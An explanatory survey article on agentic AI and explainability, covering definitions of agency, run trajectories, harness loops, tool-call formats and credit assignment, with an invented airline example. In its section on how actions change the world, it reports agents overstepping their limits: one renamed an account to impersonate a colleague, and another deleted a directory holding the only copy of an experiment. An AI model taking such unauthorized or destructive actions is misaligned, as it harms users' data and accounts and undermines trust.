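# Agentic AI systems: what they are, and how explanation changes when AI acts over many steps

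## How does acting over many steps differ from making one prediction?

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and acting, with some freedom over the path it takes. Researchers differ on which systems count as agents, but most systems now called agents are built around a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and customer-service programs that can change a booking. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex AI systems understandable to people, is older than these agents, and its best-known methods explain one output at a time. To judge whether such methods can also explain an agent's behaviour, we need to know how a series of actions differs from a single answer.

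### One input, one output

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted using example data. Using the trained model once to turn an input x into an output y is called an inference, written y = f(x). *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that sorts job adverts into information-technology (IT) jobs and all others, so x is the advert's text and y is the label. The simpler of the paper's two classifiers gives each word in the advert a score, multiplies it by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The word "software" raises the probability that the job is in IT, and "accounting" lowers it.

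Labelling an advert with a classifier is an example of static prediction, where people judge a system on a single output for a given input. They compare the label with the advert to see whether it is right. A mistake on one advert doesn't affect the next, because the classifier's output doesn't determine which advert comes next.

### A run of actions

An agent needs more notation, since it does not stop after its first output. An action is whatever the agent does next. Often it is a tool call, in which the model asks outside software to do something, such as search a database or cancel a reservation. What comes back, perhaps a search result or a customer's reply, is an observation. The state is everything that bears on what happens next. In order, these make up a run, which many papers call a trajectory:

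τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT)

The letters stand for state, action and observation, the numbers count the steps, and T marks the end. The stored log of a run is called its trace. The notation comes from Chaduvula and colleagues, who define correctness and failure over the full trajectory rather than any single decision.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, draw the same contrast in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They treat training a language model on human preferences as a problem with one step (T = 1). The model receives a prompt and gives one response, a scorer assigns it a reward r(a), and the episode ends. An agent acts over more than one step (T > 1). The next state follows from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a), so the same action in the same state can lead to different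 next states, and the agent observes only part of the state. Training then aims to maximize the expected value of the sum of rewards over the run, R(s0, a0) + γR(s1, a1) + γ²R(s2, a2) + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Authors differ over what s covers. Chaduvula and colleagues use it for the agent's internal state, and Zhang and colleagues use it for the full state of the world. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include both. This broader definition is the most useful for studying failure, because an agent's record may not match the condition of the outside world, and describing that mismatch requires both.

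An invented example shows how that happens. A customer asks an airline's service agent to move a flight to a later date.

1. The agent looks up the booking. The record shows a fare that allows no changes.
2. It reads the airline's policy on changes.
3. It writes in its working notes that the fare allows changes. This is wrong.
4. It searches for flights on the later date and finds one.
5. It describes the switch to the customer, who consents.
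6. It cancels the old booking.
7. It tries to put the value of the old ticket towards the new flight, and the reservation system refuses.
8. It reports to the customer that the old booking is gone and that there is no new one.

Several of the rules come from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in simulated customer service. Under that policy, an agent may not modify basic economy flights, and it must list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes the booking database. The agent must check the fare rules itself because the booking software does not, and the software will process a cancellation that breaks them. The right outcome here was an unchanged database and a message telling the customer why.

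Most of the eight steps look competent on their own. The flight search worked, the agent asked for consent before it cancelled, and the final report was honest. Only by looking at the whole run can we see that the customer ended up without a flight. Wang and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging a run. Task completion requires that the final state meets the goal. Policy-compliant completion also requires that the agent had authority for every action. Many tests measure something closer to task completion. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, computes its score from the final state of the database and the agent's messages to the user.

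### What the extra steps change

An agent's outputs shape its later inputs. Once the false note from step 3 is in the agent's record, the model receives it as part of its input at steps 4, 5 and 6, and each of those steps is a reasonable response to that input. This problem predates language-model agents. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that when future observations depend on earlier actions, this breaks the common assumption in statistical learning that examples arrive independently and from one unchanging source. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver may drift towards the kerb and then face views that the driver never had to deal with.

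*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors follow one another in recorded runs, using human-verified labels of whether each step was correct. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors causing later errors may not explain the whole gap, because a hard stretch of a task can produce two wrong steps in a row even if neither influences the other. These frequencies alone cannot separate the two causes. Nothing comparable happens with the job classifier, because it processes each advert separately.

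Actions also change the world. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's non-text actions into those that acquire information and those that modify the environment. In the airline run, steps 1, 2 and 4 only fetch information, while step 6 destroys a booking. Wiping the agent's notes and starting again from step 1 would not bring the booking back. Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run that also left a lasting change. An agent in a simulated software company needed an answer from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, altered anything outside the agent. Those two actions caused the damage, and nobody restored the account's name.

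A check of the final result can miss such changes. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the test still scored the run as solved.

Static predictions, like agents' actions, can alter the world. *Performative Prediction* (2023) revisits the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that an economic forecast with enough authority would influence the outcomes it aimed to predict. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road it marks as congested. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of such effects, treats them as a shift in the data after a model is deployed. A forecast typically affects outcomes through people who read it and then decide what to do, whereas the airline agent cancels the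 booking itself and encounters the consequence one step later, within the same task.

Finally, an error can surface long after the agent made it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that worked through a command line. They marked three moments in each run: the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible evidence that something was wrong. Half of the runs had reached the first moment by step 7, the second by about step 12, and the third by about step 16. The models date from 2025, so these step numbers may not hold for current ones, and agents that never recovered might still have been able to. In the airline run, the three moments fall at steps 3, 6 and 7. Until step 6, correcting one line of notes would have fixed the error, but afterwards the airline would have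 had to reinstate a ticket.

An error can be detectable well before it causes a visible failure. The booking record in step 1 already contradicted the note in step 3, and this appears to be common. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, they found evidence that contradicted the error before the failure showed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model made these annotations and the study reports no human check of them, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Using human-verified labels, Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that was correct in itself, so someone who inspects only the last output of such a run will usually find nothing wrong with it.

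### What stays the same

Each step of a run is still an ordinary inference. At step 3, the model received a text containing the customer's request, the booking record and the policy, and produced the note. This is y = f(x) again, where x is everything the agent's software had given the model by then. A developer could examine this step the way an analyst examines the job classifier, for instance by asking which words of the policy most influenced the note.

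Long internal reasoning does not make a system agentic either. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, using each piece as input for the next, and some models write pages of working before they answer a mathematics question. But nothing outside the model responds or changes during this process. Chaduvula and colleagues explicitly classify models with iterative internal computation as static whenever the evaluation concerns a single prediction, such as the final answer.

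The difference therefore lies more in how a model is used than in what kind of model it is. The same language model makes a static prediction when it labels a customer's letter as a complaint, and becomes part of an agent when it goes on to look up the booking and arrange a refund. *Agentic AI*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, likewise says that agentic AI differs from conventional generative AI in behaviour, not architecture.

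### What an explanation is for

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) defines explainable AI as the field that develops and applies algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems, where an explanation shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. SHAP and LIME, two of the best-known methods, do this by scoring how much parts of the input influenced the output. The paper lists five purposes for explanations: to win acceptance for a system, to justify an individual decision, to expose faulty reasoning so that people can correct it, to improve the model, and to help people learn about the system and its domain. An unfaithful explanation, meaning one that does not reflect what actually produced the behaviour, can fail at all five. The paper's example is a credit decision whose explanation cites the applicant's stable employment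 when the model did not use employment.

The wording about a specific input and a specific output fits the job classifier better than the airline agent, but other definitions are broader. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. An output can be an action, such as a self-driving car's navigation. This definition isn't limited to single predictions, so if standard methods fall short for agents, the cause must lie in how the methods work.

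Phillips and colleagues also stress that the purpose of an explanation depends on its audience. The airline's customer wants to know why the ticket is gone, an auditor wants to know whether the agent had authority to cancel it, and a developer wants to prevent it from happening again. A developer who read an accurate explanation of step 6 alone would learn that the notes described the fare as changeable and that the customer had agreed, but not that the mistake happened three steps earlier.

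## Which AI systems count as agentic?

The airline's service agent is easy to tell apart from the job classifier, but many systems fall between the two, such as a chatbot that looks up a document before it answers. Authors disagree about which of these count as agents. In a 2024 blog post, *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition.

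### Systems that perceive and act

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the best-known definition in their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that change something. A thermostat qualifies because it senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter*. The textbook treats autonomy separately. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote a later edition, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. By that standard, a thermostat is an agent with almost no autonomy.

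Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to distinguish software agents from programs in general. Their definition requires a system to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. The last condition excludes the job classifier, whose labels don't affect which advert comes next, but the thermostat meets it because heating a room changes the next temperature reading.

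In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings instead defined agency by a list of properties. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarizes their "weak notion of agency" as autonomy, the ability to interact with other agents, timely responses to the environment, and proactiveness, which means taking the initiative towards a goal. A thermostat does not meet this weak notion because it only reacts. A stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

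Wooldridge and Jennings also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent thinks this has largely happened, and cites two papers from one AI conference as an example. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are systems trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek.

### Agency as a matter of degree

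Many recent authors ask how agentic a system is, and leave open whether it is an agent. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. They divide it into four components and illustrate each with a comparison:

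- Goal complexity: a system that answers questions about law and programming ranks above a classifier that only sorts text into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity: a system that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability: a human service representative can deal with an unprecedented request, and a rule-based service program can't.
- Independent execution: a car that drives itself in certain conditions ranks above a car that always needs a driver.

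Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and a model like GPT-4. They also distinguish agenticness from consciousness and from having a physical body.

This definition is awkward for anyone who studies failures because it measures what a system can achieve, and independent execution depends on how reliably the system reaches its goals. Taken literally, the definition makes an unreliable system less agentic, even though Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from performance on a given task. The airline agent pursued a goal throughout its run, and its failure needs explaining because it acted as an agent.

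The problem is smaller for Chan and colleagues, because only one of their four characteristics, underspecification, refers to accomplishing a goal. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions over a long period. Someone who writes a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and compile the notes, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

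It is hard to describe agency without using some threshold. Chan and colleagues decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks, yet they also write that many factory robots have no agency, despite being highly autonomous, because the robots' actions affect only the product they are making.

Directness of impact matters most for safety. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed agents, uses the same four characteristics to explain what is new about the risks. A chatbot often does harm through a person, such as someone who runs malicious code it wrote, whereas an agentic system can hack a website itself.

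Kapoor and colleagues collected the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic, without offering their own definition, and found three clusters. The first concerns the environment and the goals, including how long the task takes and whether the system is told how to proceed. The second concerns the user, including whether they can give instructions in ordinary language and how much they need to supervise. The third concerns design, including whether the system uses tools, makes plans, and lets a language model determine the order of operations. A system can score high on one cluster and low on the others. For example, a program that plans and uses tools to solve toy puzzles under close supervision scores high only on design.

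Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and turned the idea of degrees into numbered levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy, which they adapted from the levels of driving automation, runs from systems that act only as a person dictates to systems that nobody oversees. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and sequence, and at the top to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

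| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Far more capable models have since replaced both language models, but the ratings still show why it is hard to rank systems in a single order. AlphaGo is rated more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but lower on every other dimension. Which of them is "more agentic" depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign no weights. Their scales also set a minimum for agency, so something with no goal, or no way to influence an environment, is not an agent.

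The efficacy scale doesn't fit software agents well. It sorts environments into simulated, "mediated" (where a system affects the outside world only through people) and physical (where it handles tangible objects). The airline agent cancels a real booking with no person in between and touches nothing tangible, so it fits none of the three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do expect that particular uses may require adjustments.

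### A causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for a definition of an agent that people could check by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

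Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

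and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram with two layers. One layer holds the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. The other holds the "mechanisms" that govern them, namely the mouse's decision rule and the values of p and q. If changing q changes the decision rule, the diagram gets an arrow from one to the other, and their algorithm uses such arrows to identify agents.

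A thermostat on its own is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching as before and make a cold room colder. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy stays fixed once training ends.

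A coding agent is harder to classify. Its model's settings also stay fixed while it works, but an error message can show that a command now does something different, and the agent may then choose another command. One could describe this as a policy that adapts, or as an unchanging policy that received a new input. The underlying weakness, according to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. The paper adds that the algorithm is theoretical and that people can't apply it in practice.

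Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition but replace the diagram with three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system must generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes so as to maintain or improve its performance. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Miehling and colleagues exclude a thermostat because, although it generates actions, it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. They give a language model a modest rating on all three conditions, since it keeps track of a session, has learned which responses go with which prompts, and adjusts to what it reads. They rate a self-driving car higher on the second condition because it models how steering and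 braking will change its position and speed.

### A minimum requirement, then a scale

Bent combines the two approaches. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Bent then grades systems that meet these requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, with mostly low grades, but simple chatbots and classifiers do not.

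Bent's classification of particular systems does not follow neatly from the three requirements. Bent excludes expert systems, older programs that apply hand-written rules, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not one of the requirements, and by Bent's own account the vacuum cleaner cannot improve with experience either. Language models with tools are an "edge case" whose status depends on how developers built them.

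Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines agentic systems more strictly, as persistent, autonomous and goal-directed systems that operate in open environments. Open environments are unpredictable, and nobody has supplied a complete model of what matters and what each action will do, so the system has to interpret observations and tools from descriptions of them. Foster writes an agent as (G, Π, M, E), where G is the goal, M is memory and E is the set of available actions and observations. Π, the important part, is a policy generator that works out a course of action while the system runs.

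This excludes much software that runs for months without help. A Kubernetes operator, for example, watches a group of computers and corrects any departure from a specified condition. It persists, acts unprompted and serves an objective, but its developer chose the corrections in advance. Foster also excludes a language model with no memory, because it does not pursue goals from one interaction to the next.

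Software called Remote Agent was already generating plans for a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster distinguishes current agents from such planners on the grounds that engineers had to give the planners an explicit model of the possible states and the effects of each action, while current agents manage without a complete one. Foster still presents the distinction as a continuum, from a fixed procedure through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generation.

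Foster uses "autonomous" to mean deciding when to act instead of only answering requests. This is stricter than the examples require, since many coding agents start work only when somebody gives them a task. Yet Foster counts a system as an agent if it keeps context across conversations and chooses its own actions towards a user's objective. In practice, then, how a system chooses its actions matters more than who starts it.

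### Who decides the path?

Software developers have a simpler version of this distinction. *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates workflows from agents. In a workflow, a programmer's code determines the order in which models and tools operate, while in an agent the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems." Bent quotes a similar definition from the software company LangChain, in which an agent uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which operation comes next.

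A workflow can involve many model calls. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model writes an outline, the outline is checked against certain criteria, and a model then writes the document. Each call may produce unexpected text, but the order of the steps never changes. Agents suit problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or code the path in advance. They also cost more, and their errors can compound, so Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. For many applications, a single model call with some retrieved documents is enough.

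A developer could rebuild the airline's service agent as a workflow. Code would look up the booking, compare the fare with the rules and stop if the fare allowed no changes. A model would interpret the customer's message and write the reply, but it could not cancel a ticket. The customer in the earlier example would have kept the original flight. But the workflow could not handle a request its developer had not foreseen.

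The boundary between workflows and agents is not perfectly sharp. In one design that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks, hands them to other models and combines the results. The code fixes this pattern, but the model decides what the subtasks are. It would be more accurate to ask which decisions the model makes than whether it makes them all.

### Does "agentic" mean several agents?

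The meaning of "agentic" is also disputed. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, use "AI agent" for a single system that performs a specific task and reserve "agentic AI" for several specialized agents that divide up a goal and coordinate. Their examples of AI agents include a smart thermostat, email filters and a version of ChatGPT that searches the web. Their example of agentic AI is a house in which separate agents handle weather forecasts, energy prices and security, and share information. The thermostat fits their own account badly, because they describe AI agents as systems driven by large language or image models.

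Miehling and colleagues also define an agentic system as a collection of agents that interact with people and an environment. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) follow Sapkota and colleagues in their definitions, although they write of "one or multiple agents" in their introduction. Separate papers led by Shavit, Chan and Foster define "agentic" by the degree or kind of agency and don't require a particular number of agents.

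The broader usage is more helpful for studying explanation. A coding agent that works alone for hours already changes files and produces outputs that shape its later inputs. Under the narrower usage, it would become agentic AI only if a developer split it into, say, a "planner" and a "coder", even if the two ran on the same model and together did the same work as before. Coordination brings its own problems, such as agents misunderstanding each other, but the term "multi-agent system" already covers that case. Readers need to check which meaning a paper uses, since a claim about "agentic AI" may apply only to groups of agents.

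### Six cases

The table below applies the definitions to six systems. The thermostat has a fixed setting. The spam filter is a trained classifier that moves messages to a junk folder. The chatbot has no tools and no memory beyond the conversation. A second version of the chatbot can search a collection of documents once before it answers. The workflow looks up a booking, has a model draft a reply and sends it, always in that order. The coding agent edits files, runs tests and decides what to do next.

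| Definition | Thermostat | Spam filter | Chatbot | Chatbot with one search | Fixed workflow | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues (a degree) | Low | Low | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | High |
| Kenton and colleagues, designers not counted | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Probably |
| Miehling and colleagues (a degree) | None | None | Some | Some | Unclear | More |
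| Bent | No | No | No | Edge case | Probably not | Yes |
| Foster | No | No | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not covered | Not covered | No | No | Workflow | Agent |
| Sapkota and colleagues | AI agent, if smart | AI agent | No | AI agent | Probably not | AI agent |

Some of these verdicts come from the cited works, including Kenton's and Miehling's on the thermostat, Bent's on classifiers and simple chatbots, and Sapkota's on email filters. The others apply criteria from those works to cases the works do not discuss, and are open to argument. For instance, the textbook verdicts on the chatbots depend on counting reading and writing text as perceiving and acting.

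The coding agent meets every definition, though Sapkota and colleagues call it agentic AI only if it works with other agents. The thermostat and the spam filter meet the older, broad definition but not most of the newer ones. The main disagreements are about the chatbot, the workflow and the document search. The chatbot and the workflow each get a mixed result on the scale of Chan and colleagues. The chatbot works out how to answer but affects the world only through its reader, while the workflow sends messages directly but follows steps that a programmer wrote. The document search is a tool call that changes nothing outside the system, so authors who look for tool use accept it, but Bent's requirement of a lasting effect counts against it.

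### A threshold or a scale?

A single threshold for what counts as agentic leaves out too much detail for research. Bent observes that several agent benchmarks test features of agency without properly defining an agent, so each reflects its creators' assumptions. A single score would be no better, because authors disagree about what to include in it. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality, which Shavit and colleagues explicitly treat as separate. Bent therefore sensibly recommends that researchers state which dimensions they studied, and to what degree, whichever list they prefer. A study of explanation should report at least whether the model chose the path, whether its outputs fed into later steps, and whether its actions changed anything outside it.

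There are reasonable objections to a stricter definition of "agentic". Bent attributes one to researchers such as Andrew Ng, who favour an inclusive definition because a strict one might exclude useful work. Another is that nobody can impose terminology on a field this large. Asking authors to describe their systems more fully avoids both problems, since it lets them keep the label.

A threshold is more useful to engineers, and Anthropic's is a good one because it affects how they test. If a programmer has fixed the path, testers can check each branch before release. If a model generates the path as it goes, the particular policy doesn't exist in advance, as Foster notes, so testers have to examine the model instead.

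Regulators probably need both a scale of agency and cutoffs on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that applying identical standards to very different agents creates either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. They suggest periodic review for a system that automates a single task, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the system if it is highly autonomous. But a legal duty has to begin at some point on the scale, so regulators must still choose cutoffs. These should apply to the deployed system and not to the model alone, since the same model can move up several levels when a developer gives it tools.

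Regulators can also use a different threshold from engineers. A fixed workflow that cancels tickets automatically is not an agent in Anthropic's sense, but a mistake in its code could leave a customer without a flight, just as the airline's agent did. A rule to protect passengers would therefore have to cover both systems.

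## How does a language model become an agent?

A language model on its own can write that it has cancelled a booking, but it can't cancel it. Foster calls such a model a stateless inference engine because it keeps nothing from one use to the next. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside an ordinary program, called a harness, which carries out the model's requests and calls the model again with the results. *Pi Durable* (2026), Earendil's announcement of its own harness, defines a harness as storage plus the machinery for running conversations with language models.

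### The loop

The harness starts by putting together a text that contains the developer's instructions, the goal and a description of each tool. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, points out that Claude never receives the code behind a tool, only its description and later its results. Everything the model receives at a given step is its context. The harness then runs a loop:

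```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal
repeat up to N times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and return output
    for each tool call in output:
        result = run(tool call)
        context = context + result
    if length(context) > budget:
        context = compress(context)
```

The loop usually stops when the model returns text without a tool call. It also stops after N passes, when the output reaches a length limit, or when the model refuses the request. In customer service, text without a tool call is often a message to the customer. The harness delivers it and restarts the loop when the customer replies, as it did when the customer consented at step 5 of the airline run.

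Ordinary code runs the tool call, so a developer can put checks there. The airline's cancellation tool could compare the fare with the rules and return an error if they don't allow the cancellation. The program then adds the error to the context like any other result, and the model continues from there. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times before it apologizes to the user.

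### The messages behind steps 1 to 3

A tool call is a short piece of structured text. In Anthropic's format, the airline agent's request for the booking at step 1 could look like this (the tools and the booking are invented):

```
{ "type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1", "name": "get_booking",
  "input": { "booking_id": "K7Q2MX" } }
```

The harness looks up the booking and adds the result to the context, with the same identifier so that the model can match the two:

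```
{ "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_1",
  "content": "Departs 12 May. Basic economy. No changes." }
```

At step 2, the model asks for the policy, and the harness returns it:

```
{ "type": "tool_use", "id": "call_2", "name": "get_policy",
  "input": { "topic": "changes" } }

{ "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_2",
  "content": "Basic economy: no changes. Other fares: changes allowed." }
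```

At step 3, the model writes the false note:

```
{ "type": "tool_use", "id": "call_3", "name": "write_note",
  "input": { "text": "Fare allows changes. Find flights on 19 May." } }

{ "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_3",
  "content": "Note saved." }
```

"Note saved" confirms only that the harness stored the text, since nothing in the loop compares the note with the booking. At step 4, the context contains the correct record, the policy and the false note, so the model could still catch the contradiction.

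OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same exchange under different field names. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in information that their code already has. For example, if the customer has logged in, the code can supply the booking number, so the model can't get it wrong.

### From worked examples to training

An influential early version of this loop was ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". Researchers had already shown that language models answer some questions better when they first write out their reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Others had used language models to choose actions for robots and web browsers. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by treating reasoning as another kind of action. A ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions that affect the environment and L is the set of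 all possible texts. A text from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, where it can influence later choices.

In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues used an existing model, Google's PaLM-540B, without further training. They put a few hand-written examples of thoughts, actions and observations in its prompt. For questions and fact-checking, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The table gives success rates in percent on four tests. HotpotQA has questions that require several Wikipedia passages, FEVER has claims to verify, ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

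| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (best prompt) | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly below reasoning without tools, but it failed in different ways. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. ReAct made more reasoning errors (47% against 16%) and sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. The gains were larger in the household game and the shop, where ReAct also beat earlier systems that had learned from thousands of examples. Its 71% score in the household game came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%.

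Later work disputed the reason for these gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance in tasks such as ALFWorld depended mainly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and little on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. This is plausible, because Yao and colleagues gave the model two worked examples of the same type of household task it was then tested on. But they also showed that removing the thoughts from those examples lowered the score, so some written guidance probably helped, even if its position and content mattered less than they believed.

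Developers now rely much less on hand-written examples because they train models to use tools. Yao and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. One with 8 billion parameters then did better on HotpotQA than a prompted model with 62 billion. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, which a survey by Zhang and colleagues describes as now a standard part of building agents. Anthropic reports that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for tasks such as editing files and running commands, so Claude uses those tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. OpenAI warns that adding examples to a tool's description may make reasoning models perform worse.

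### Which step earned the reward?

In reinforcement learning on whole runs, the model attempts each task several times inside a harness. A program then checks the result, for instance by running tests on the finished code, and gives each run a reward R. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the actions in well-rewarded runs become more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to

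(R − b) × [∇ log π(a0 | c0) + ∇ log π(a1 | c1) + …]

Here π(a | c) is the probability of action a in context c, and ∇ stands for the change in the model's settings that would raise that probability fastest. The baseline b is often the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The factor (R − b) is the same for every action in a run, whether or not the action helped.

Suppose the airline agent attempts its task four times. In two runs, it writes a correct note, leaves the booking alone and gets a reward of 1. In the other two, it writes the false note, cancels the ticket and gets 0. Training scores each action by subtracting the average reward, 0.5, from its run's reward, so every action gets +0.5 in a successful run and −0.5 in a failed one. The booking lookup appears in all four runs, so its scores add up to zero. The correct note totals +1 and the false note −1. Training can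 therefore discourage the false note without anyone identifying it as the mistake.

But the honest report at step 8, that the old booking is gone, also gets −1, because it appears only in the failed runs. With many more attempts this would tend to even out, because some runs would reach the same position, report it differently and earn no more reward. With only a handful of failures, training can't separate the mistake from what followed it. A developer could reward each step instead, but then a person or a program has to judge every step, and may judge wrongly. So even a training process that works well on average doesn't show which step made a particular run succeed or fail.

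### What stays in the context

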